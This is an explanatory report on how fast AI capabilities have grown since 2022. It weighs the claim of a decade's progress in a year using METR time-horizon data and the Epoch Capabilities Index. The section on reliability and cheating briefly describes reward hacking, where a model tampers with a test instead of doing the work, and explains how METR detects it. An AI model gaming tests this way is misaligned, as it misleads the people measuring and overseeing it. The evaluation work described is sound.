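# The Pace of AI Progress Since 2022, and Whether a Decade's Advance Could Come Within a Year

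## What "a decade's progress in a year" means

The pace of AI progress is how quickly artificial intelligence systems become more capable. It became a public question in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out written requests. Four years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference audience that progress had sped up sharply during 2026 and would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Laboratory leaders and forecasters, including Altman, have also talked about ten years of progress in one. Whether that is happening, or could happen soon, depends largely on what kind of progress is meant, and people have meant different things.

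### Frontier models, compute and benchmarks

The systems at issue are mostly large language models: networks of billions of adjustable numbers that take in text, and by now images and much else, and produce text in reply. A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, released or not. The "or not" has come to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 going through internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The data included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), recounts. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

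Developers make such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or fragment in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the right continuation a little more likely. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Since 2024 developers have relied on this second stage to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, credits these models with much better results on tasks that need logical thinking.

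Both stages use compute, the number of calculations it takes to train or run a model. A developer who wants a better model can use more compute or improve algorithmic efficiency by finding methods that get more from the same compute. Researchers often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute.

People compare AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), a post on the blog Second Thoughts, describes how models soon ace each test (known as saturation), someone writes a harder one, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old. Nor could anyone have predicted from a 2013 chart of speech-recognition scores that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. This report uses two units of progress meant to address these problems. The time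 horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for general ability that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

### Where the phrase comes from

The ratio of ten to one appeared in at least five places between June 2024 and June 2025, each time with a condition attached.

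Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the earliest and most exact account. *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes AI systems taking over AI research, perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents working day and night, and "compressing a decade of algorithmic progress" into a year or less. Algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, so a decade's progress would be five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Aschenbrenner thought a tenfold speed-up was conservative. He expected research effort to rise a millionfold, but thought limited computing power for experiments would cancel most of the gain. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) found the series useful but warned that it relied on a lot of speculation.

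That October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the same ratio to biology and medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guessed that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew of the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR for some 25 years before anyone saw how to use it. This pattern suggests a shortage of talent, which AI could relieve.

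A looser version appeared at the end of 2024, when Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge in AI breakthroughs* (2024) reported that Altman expected AI far beyond human ability to make each year as revolutionary as a decade. In March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, wrote of "a century in a decade" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They meant the arrival within ten years of all the technology one would expect by 2125 if the last century's rate continued. They, too, assumed AI that can stand in for human researchers.

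In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that if we can do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress will obviously be quite different. This is his best-known sentence on the subject, and it is weaker than its reputation because it is conditional, gives no date and does not claim that such a speedup is under way. It follows a remark about using AI to speed up AI research, and the only nearby figure that sounds measured is that scientists reported being two or three times more productive. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Altman was describing researchers who use AI as a tool, not yet AI improving itself without them.

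### Ability, discovery and social change

The phrase can mean at least three things. The first is that models gain as much ability in a year as they would otherwise have gained in ten. Aschenbrenner's claim covers only part of this, since it is about algorithms, which are one source of ability among several. The second is about scientific discovery, which is where Amodei, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, apply their tenfold figure. The third is that society and the economy change as much in a year as they otherwise would in a decade. Hardly anyone claims this outright, though it is probably what many people take the phrase to mean.

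The first could come true without the second, because a more able model doesn't make cells divide faster. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists already lack the accelerator data to choose between their theories, and even cleverer theorists might be held back by the same lack of data. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development.

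For laboratory science, a decade's progress in a year is harder to achieve than a century's in a decade, even though the ratio is the same. Amodei reckons that even a fast drug takes about a year from start to finish, so a ten-year window leaves room for several rounds of trial and correction, and a one-year window for only one. He was therefore "very skeptical" of getting 100 years of biology in a single year, but open to getting 1,000 years in five to ten.

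Discovery and social change can also move at different speeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, they argue, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In his essay, Altman describes a milder change, in which people in the 2030s still love their families and swim in lakes.

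Ability is the only one of the three with anything like a unit. Nobody knows how to convert discoveries such as CRISPR into years of progress in biology, for example. The arithmetic below is therefore about ability.

### Why exponential growth is not enough

AI progress is often called exponential, but exponential growth at a constant rate will never fit a decade's progress into a year, because a quantity that doubles every *d* months goes through the same number of doublings, 12/*d*, every year. Altman says exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

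The temptation comes from looking at raw amounts. Fox gives 7 months as the long-run doubling time of the time horizon, which works out at a factor of 3.3 a year. Suppose the best model can handle one-hour tasks in January. By the next January the figure is 3.3 hours, so a single year has added 2.3 hours, more than all of previous history put together. The year after will do the same again. In raw hours, then, "more progress this year than in the last decade" is true every year on a perfectly steady curve, and it tells nobody whether anything has sped up. Counting doublings gets rid of the illusion. (It has a cost: it treats the step from one minute to two as equal to the step from one week to two, which is a convention and not a discovery about intelligence.)

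The claim requires faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. Company revenue has grown this way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. The doubling time therefore fell from about 7 months to 5 and then 4. But Todd also shows how this can happen without a feedback loop. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up, until the total is growing about tenfold a year.

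Even those figures fall far short of a decade's progress in a year. A pace multiplier measures this by dividing the current rate of progress by the rate in a stated earlier period. For a quantity that keeps doubling, the multiplier is the old doubling time divided by the new one. Comparing revenue growth in 2026 with revenue growth in 2024 gives a multiplier of about 1.8, while a decade's progress in a year requires 10.

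### Two conversions

At one doubling every 7 months, the time horizon would double about 17 times in a decade, growing roughly 145,000-fold. To grow that much in a single year, it would have to double about every three weeks.

This measure is hard to apply to a full decade of progress. Fox puts Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time of writing, at a horizon of about 12 hours. Seventeen doublings would raise that to more than 800 years of full-time work for one person. Fox doubts that horizons mean much beyond a year, since people can usually break larger projects into pieces of that size. Nobody could observe a full decade's progress in a year on this scale, but a few three-week doublings in a row would be enough evidence that AI had reached that pace.

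The ECI is simpler because its trend is roughly a straight line. At 8 points a year, a decade's progress is 80 points, so making that progress in one year would mean gaining nearly 7 points a month.

Rodriguez illustrates the older pace with two years of progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not process images. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace messaging app. A decade's progress in a year would mean five advances of that size in one year.

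Several published figures of around 10 do not mean that AI progress is ten times as fast. The subtitle of the post *METR Time Horizons*, "Now 10x/Year", refers to growth in the time horizon. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings a year, compared with 1.6 for the roughly threefold annual growth the post gives for the period before 2024, so the pace multiplier is 2.1. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive on average. That figure describes the staff's own output, and METR estimated a multiplier of about 2 for the company's progress as a whole.

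Aschenbrenner's decade is also shorter than it sounds, because it covers only algorithmic progress. On the figures MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in 2025, training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these raised effective compute by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, 0.65 from training compute and 0.48 from algorithms. If algorithmic progress became ten times faster and training compute kept growing at the same rate, the total would be about 5.4 orders of magnitude a year, just under five times the earlier rate. A decade of algorithmic progress in a year would therefore be about five years of overall progress, at least if ability follows effective compute.

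### The choice of baseline

Whether AI makes "a decade's progress in a year" depends on the baseline rate of progress. A slower baseline means less progress in a decade, which makes the claim easier to meet. Fox notes that since 2024 the time horizon may have been doubling every 3.5 months. If that is taken as the normal rate, a decade's progress contains twice as many doublings as it would at one doubling every 7 months. The choice of baseline matters in the same way for the ECI, where the second figure below is only an illustration.

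| Baseline rate | What a decade holds | Pace that fits it into one year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles every 7 months | 17 doublings | One doubling every 3 weeks |
| Time horizon doubles every 3.5 months | 34 doublings | One doubling every 11 days |
| ECI rises 8 points a year | 80 points | 6.7 points a month |
| ECI rises 16 points a year | 160 points | 13 points a month |

The decade used for comparison can also be either a past one or the coming one as it would have gone without automated research. Aschenbrenner uses the second, comparing automated research with what human researchers *would have* found in ten years. If progress was going to slow down anyway, that decade would contain less progress than a past one. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected such a slowdown. They projected that effective training compute would grow about ten-millionfold over the following decade, whereas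 ten more years at the recent rate would have increased it more than ten-billionfold.

The most careful baseline in current use is in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the policy's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as the plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier period makes the test harder to pass. METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic also uses a period of fast progress, March 2024 to October 2025, by which time reasoning models had already arrived. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put progress at about 2 times the pace of that period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. That multiplier includes every cause of the speedup, and *Q3.5 Timelines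 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the part due to AI at about 1.7.

The multiplier would be larger if measured against the years before 2024. If the pace roughly doubled in 2024, as the time horizon suggests, and roughly doubled again at Anthropic from October 2025, the combined multiplier is about 4. This estimate is crude because it combines an industry-wide measure with a different measure from one company. Still, it shows how two people who agree on every data point can report multipliers of 2 and 4 if they use different baselines.

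A baseline that moves forward each year causes the opposite problem. If the pace doubled every year from now on, it would pass 10 times today's pace in a little over three years, but someone who always compared it with the previous year's pace would report a multiplier of 2 every time.

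## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can complete

Most discussion of acceleration in 2026 goes back to one chart, METR's plot of AI models' time horizons against their release dates. METR introduced it in March 2025 to get around benchmark saturation, since human working time can measure both ten-second and ten-hour tasks.

### From a stopwatch to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) begins with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands) takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer can score all the tasks.

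METR then timed people on these tasks, recording more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For example, successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

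Next, each model tries each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieves.

The last step is to fit a curve for each model:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and *β* that best match the model's record of successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

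If, for example, the fit gives a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.86, the model should succeed at 64% of half-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, explains that when models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. And a thousand one-hour problems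 don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand workers could each do one.

### The record since 2019

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. By April 2025 the company's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR also tried a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but it fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential. There were already hints of faster growth, though. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was about 20% faster than over the whole period, and o3 was further above the trend than chance would easily explain.

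In January 2026 METR published a revision, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024 alone, it was 89 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about seven months, partly because METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models.

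Two results from later in 2026 raised the record again. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 12 hours, twice as long as the leader two months earlier. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 16 hours or more.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
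| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Added May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January figures. They may differ slightly from its current figures because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March.

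### Running out of long tasks

The intervals for the 2026 models are so wide because the tests include too few tasks that these models fail. To place a model on the scale, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little basis for setting an upper limit. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally and called the benchmark nearly saturated. METR's results page now has a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

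Chance affects horizon estimates more when the success curve is flat, meaning that a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a *β* of about 0.58. On a curve that flat, a model that did five percentage points better on tasks near its horizon would have a horizon about 40% longer. With only a few dozen long tasks, a handful of lucky or unlucky runs can shift the success rate by that much.

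The noise matters less over longer periods. Task length grew from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Using either end of Opus 4.6's interval changes that only to about 3.5 or 5.5 months. But over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the same interval is consistent with doubling times from six weeks to more than ten months. The chart is therefore good evidence that growth has been faster since 2023 than before, but it provides almost no evidence about whether growth sped up again in the winter of 2025–26.

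METR has responded by building harder tests. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update on publicly available models, and warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. With these tasks included, some abilities still improve exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgement than on coding.

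So the growth did not occur because the test had become too easy. But the old chart already showed exponential growth, so this isn't evidence of a further speed-up. Paying several specialists to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so for longer tasks researchers tend to estimate the time needed instead of measuring it. Automatic scoring also gets harder as tasks become more open-ended.

Some people instead estimate the newest models' horizons from their scores on another index, the ECI. The writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the ECI. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index in this way to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. This extrapolation assumes that the relationship holds for tasks longer than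 those used to establish it.

### How far to trust the human times

METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite, and the rest were estimates. Even the timed tasks can mislead in either direction.

METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long experts would take in their own jobs, because the people it hires start each task without that context. In a small trial on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

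On the other hand, METR averages only the times from successful human attempts. On the two collections that supplied the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If many of the people who failed would have needed more time, the average is too short, and so are the models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for the failed attempts, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

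Neither problem changes the doubling time much if it affects short and long tasks by the same factor. If every human time were three times too long, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, an error as large as the typical spread between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation.

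The slope does change when the error grows or shrinks with task length. Kwa and colleagues encountered this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. One likely reason is that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench Verified were too low for its easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias in METR's data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart implies.

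Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance because its tasks are contrived and its human sample is too small and unrepresentative. This is a strong objection to reading "12 hours" as 12 hours of an engineer's job, and METR largely agrees about the tasks. It is a much weaker objection to the trend, which has held through several changes to the human completion times.

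### The choice of tasks

The January revision showed how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. The new task suite cut the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. These shifts helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the models themselves had not changed. METR explained that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR has also tried the method in fields outside software and found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting levels.

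The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with length from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily at most lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

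This matters for judging acceleration because frontier models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 was near the bottom of it, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was above it at about 40 minutes when it came out in December 2024. The scale may account for some of the apparent speed-up in those years, but it can't account for growth since then, because every leading model from o3 onwards lies above the easy stretch.

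### Reliability and cheating

A model that fails half the time is not much use to most employers. This is the main point of *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote after the Mythos result. Marcus also points out that the existing tasks can still measure progress if the required success rate is raised to 80% or 95%. Naam puts the Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, a length at which METR has far more tasks to test with.

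In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests such a constant failure rate. The measured gap is wider, which fits METR's observation with GPT-5 that, at any given task length, a model is well suited to some tasks and fails others every time.

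Still, the two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% reliability and every 207 days at 50%. METR expects a similar rate at higher reliability but has not measured a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

A model may also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test instead of repairing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for it in the records of each evaluation. Several people then review the suspect runs and decide whether to change the score. In January, METR also rewrote or dropped some tasks because they were too easy to game. Hacks that reviewers miss make the measured horizon too long. This risk is greatest for the longest horizons, where each long task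 has a large effect on the estimate.

### The pace multiplier

METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a pace multiplier of 1.6 relative to a doubling time of 207 days. The interval around the 131-day estimate gives multipliers from 1.3 to 1.9. The doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, for a multiplier of 2.3. Newsroom America summarized the chart as it stood before November as showing one doubling every four months, for a multiplier of about 1.7.

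These figures might be too low, because the 207-day trend includes some of the faster growth from 2024 and early 2025. But using only the older models gives nearly the same baseline. The length of tasks that models could complete rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, which is 6.7 doublings in 49 months, or one every 7.3 months. With this baseline, the multipliers become 1.7 for the period since 2023 and 2.5 for the period since 2024.

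The newest models are the hardest to judge. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months, nearly twice the old pace and in clear contrast to the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time becomes seven months and the speed-up disappears. The Mythos Preview makes this less likely, since even the bottom of its interval implies a doubling about every six months since o3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates a speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, using several measures of ability.

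A multiplier of about 2 since 2024 is therefore a reasonable reading of the chart. A multiplier of 10 would require a doubling time of three weeks, but the shortest METR has reported on its own tasks is about three months, roughly four times as long.

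## Combining many benchmarks into one index, and testing its growth for acceleration

METR's chart is based almost entirely on software tasks, and few of them are still too hard for the newest models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a wider mix of tests and adds new ones as old ones become too easy, so it provides a second way to check whether progress has sped up. It uses a statistical method to compare models that never took the same test.

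### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported. Most of the rise came within a few months. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. GPT-5.5, released in April, reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

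A chart of those scores would stay near zero, rise sharply, then go flat. But models were improving long before they could solve any Tier 4 problems, and they can keep improving now that all of them have been solved. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better.

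The steepness of the middle part depends on how the test's designers chose the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences in ability near that level but none elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of ability, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

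Percentage scores also understate progress near the top of the scale. Fable 5 failed about half as many Tier 4 problems as GPT-5.5 (12% against 25%), and Astra failed a fifth as many as Fable 5. The second step cut failures by a larger proportion, but it looks smaller on a chart of scores because it added 10 percentage points, compared with 13 for the first.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and Tier 4 did so quickly even by that standard. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but were saturated within months. It also reports invalid questions in some tests, including 42% of those in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. That is hard to believe, since GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally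 means the share of flawed questions among the 50 that a screening method ranks as most suspect, so the 42% may not apply to the whole test. Still, even a few invalid questions are enough to make the last few percent of a score meaningless.

### How the index joins the tests together

Examiners have the same problem when pupils take different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies to AI. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. A test-taker with an ability of 4 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 4.

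Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope *α* is high when a benchmark's problems are similar in difficulty, because scores then rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The formula doesn't use dates, compute or human working time, so if capability rises steadily over the years, that trend is not a product of the formula.

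Suppose every slope is 1. An older model takes an easy test and a medium one and scores 88% and 27%. A newer model takes the medium test and a hard one and scores 73% and 12%. The medium test is the only one they share, so we can set its difficulty at 0. The older model's 27% puts its capability at −1, and the newer model's 73% puts its capability at +1. A score of 88% means a model's capability is 2 units above the test's difficulty, so the easy test is at −3. A score of 12% means it is 2 units below, so the hard test is at +3.

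The formula now predicts that the older model would score 2% on the hard test and the newer one 98% on the easy test. If a third model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its capability is +3, which is 4 units above the older model's, even though the two models have no test in common.

With real data the slopes are unknown as well, and one shared test isn't enough to determine both the slope and the gap between two models. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

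Many solutions fit equally well. For example, the predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. So someone has to choose a zero and a unit, as with a thermometer. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### What a point is worth

The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to very different score gains on different tests. On a mock version of a competition for strong American high-school students, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%, according to Epoch AI. On the easier tiers of FrontierMath, they scored 1% and 25%. The same gap would hardly show on GSM8K, because GPT-4, a few index points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had already scored 92%.

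A score of 150 therefore has meaning only through its difference from other scores. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 is, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, this means that on any given test, ten more points multiply the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score.

Equal gains on the ECI are not necessarily equally useful. When the index launched, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly five points, so going from two-minute tasks to four-minute tasks would add about as many points as going from two days to four. A software company would pay far more for the second step, while someone who only wants emails proofread may gain nothing from either. The correspondence also means that a straight line on the ECI is roughly exponential growth in the time horizon, so faster-than-exponential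 growth would appear as an upward bend in the index.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But a single score can't show which subjects a model is strongest in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee split the index by subject. Astra had the highest general score at the time, 166, and scored 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A laboratory that concentrated on subjects with many benchmarks would raise its index score faster than one that improved in all the other subjects.

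### The bend in April 2024

To test whether the top score had started rising faster, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new top score on release. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the join. The best fit had the lines joining on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, a pace multiplier of 1.85. Refitting on resampled data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the multiplier and a range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

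There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on artificial data with no acceleration, and it still found one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they found a speed-up of 1.95 times, also starting in April 2024, just short of their twofold threshold for a detection. The earlier pace is also uncertain because few early models were tested on enough benchmarks. The 90% interval for the score of GPT-3.5, from 2022, runs from 104 to 122, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the earlier pace.

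GPT-4 also makes the earlier trend line look flatter, because that line ends with a long period in which no model surpassed it. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If GPT-4 was unusually advanced for its time, part of the apparent acceleration is other companies catching up.

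The bend is credible because the faster pace has lasted. Epoch AI later analyzed scores up to the summer of 2026 and found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year.

The first reasoning model came out in September, five months after the estimated bend and later than the latest date in the interval. The method may explain the gap. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the join to an earlier date. But non-reasoning models were also improving faster. Their record score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later, a gain of 11 points. Their average gain is only 6 points a year because it includes the long pause after GPT-4.

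### Eight curves and four measures

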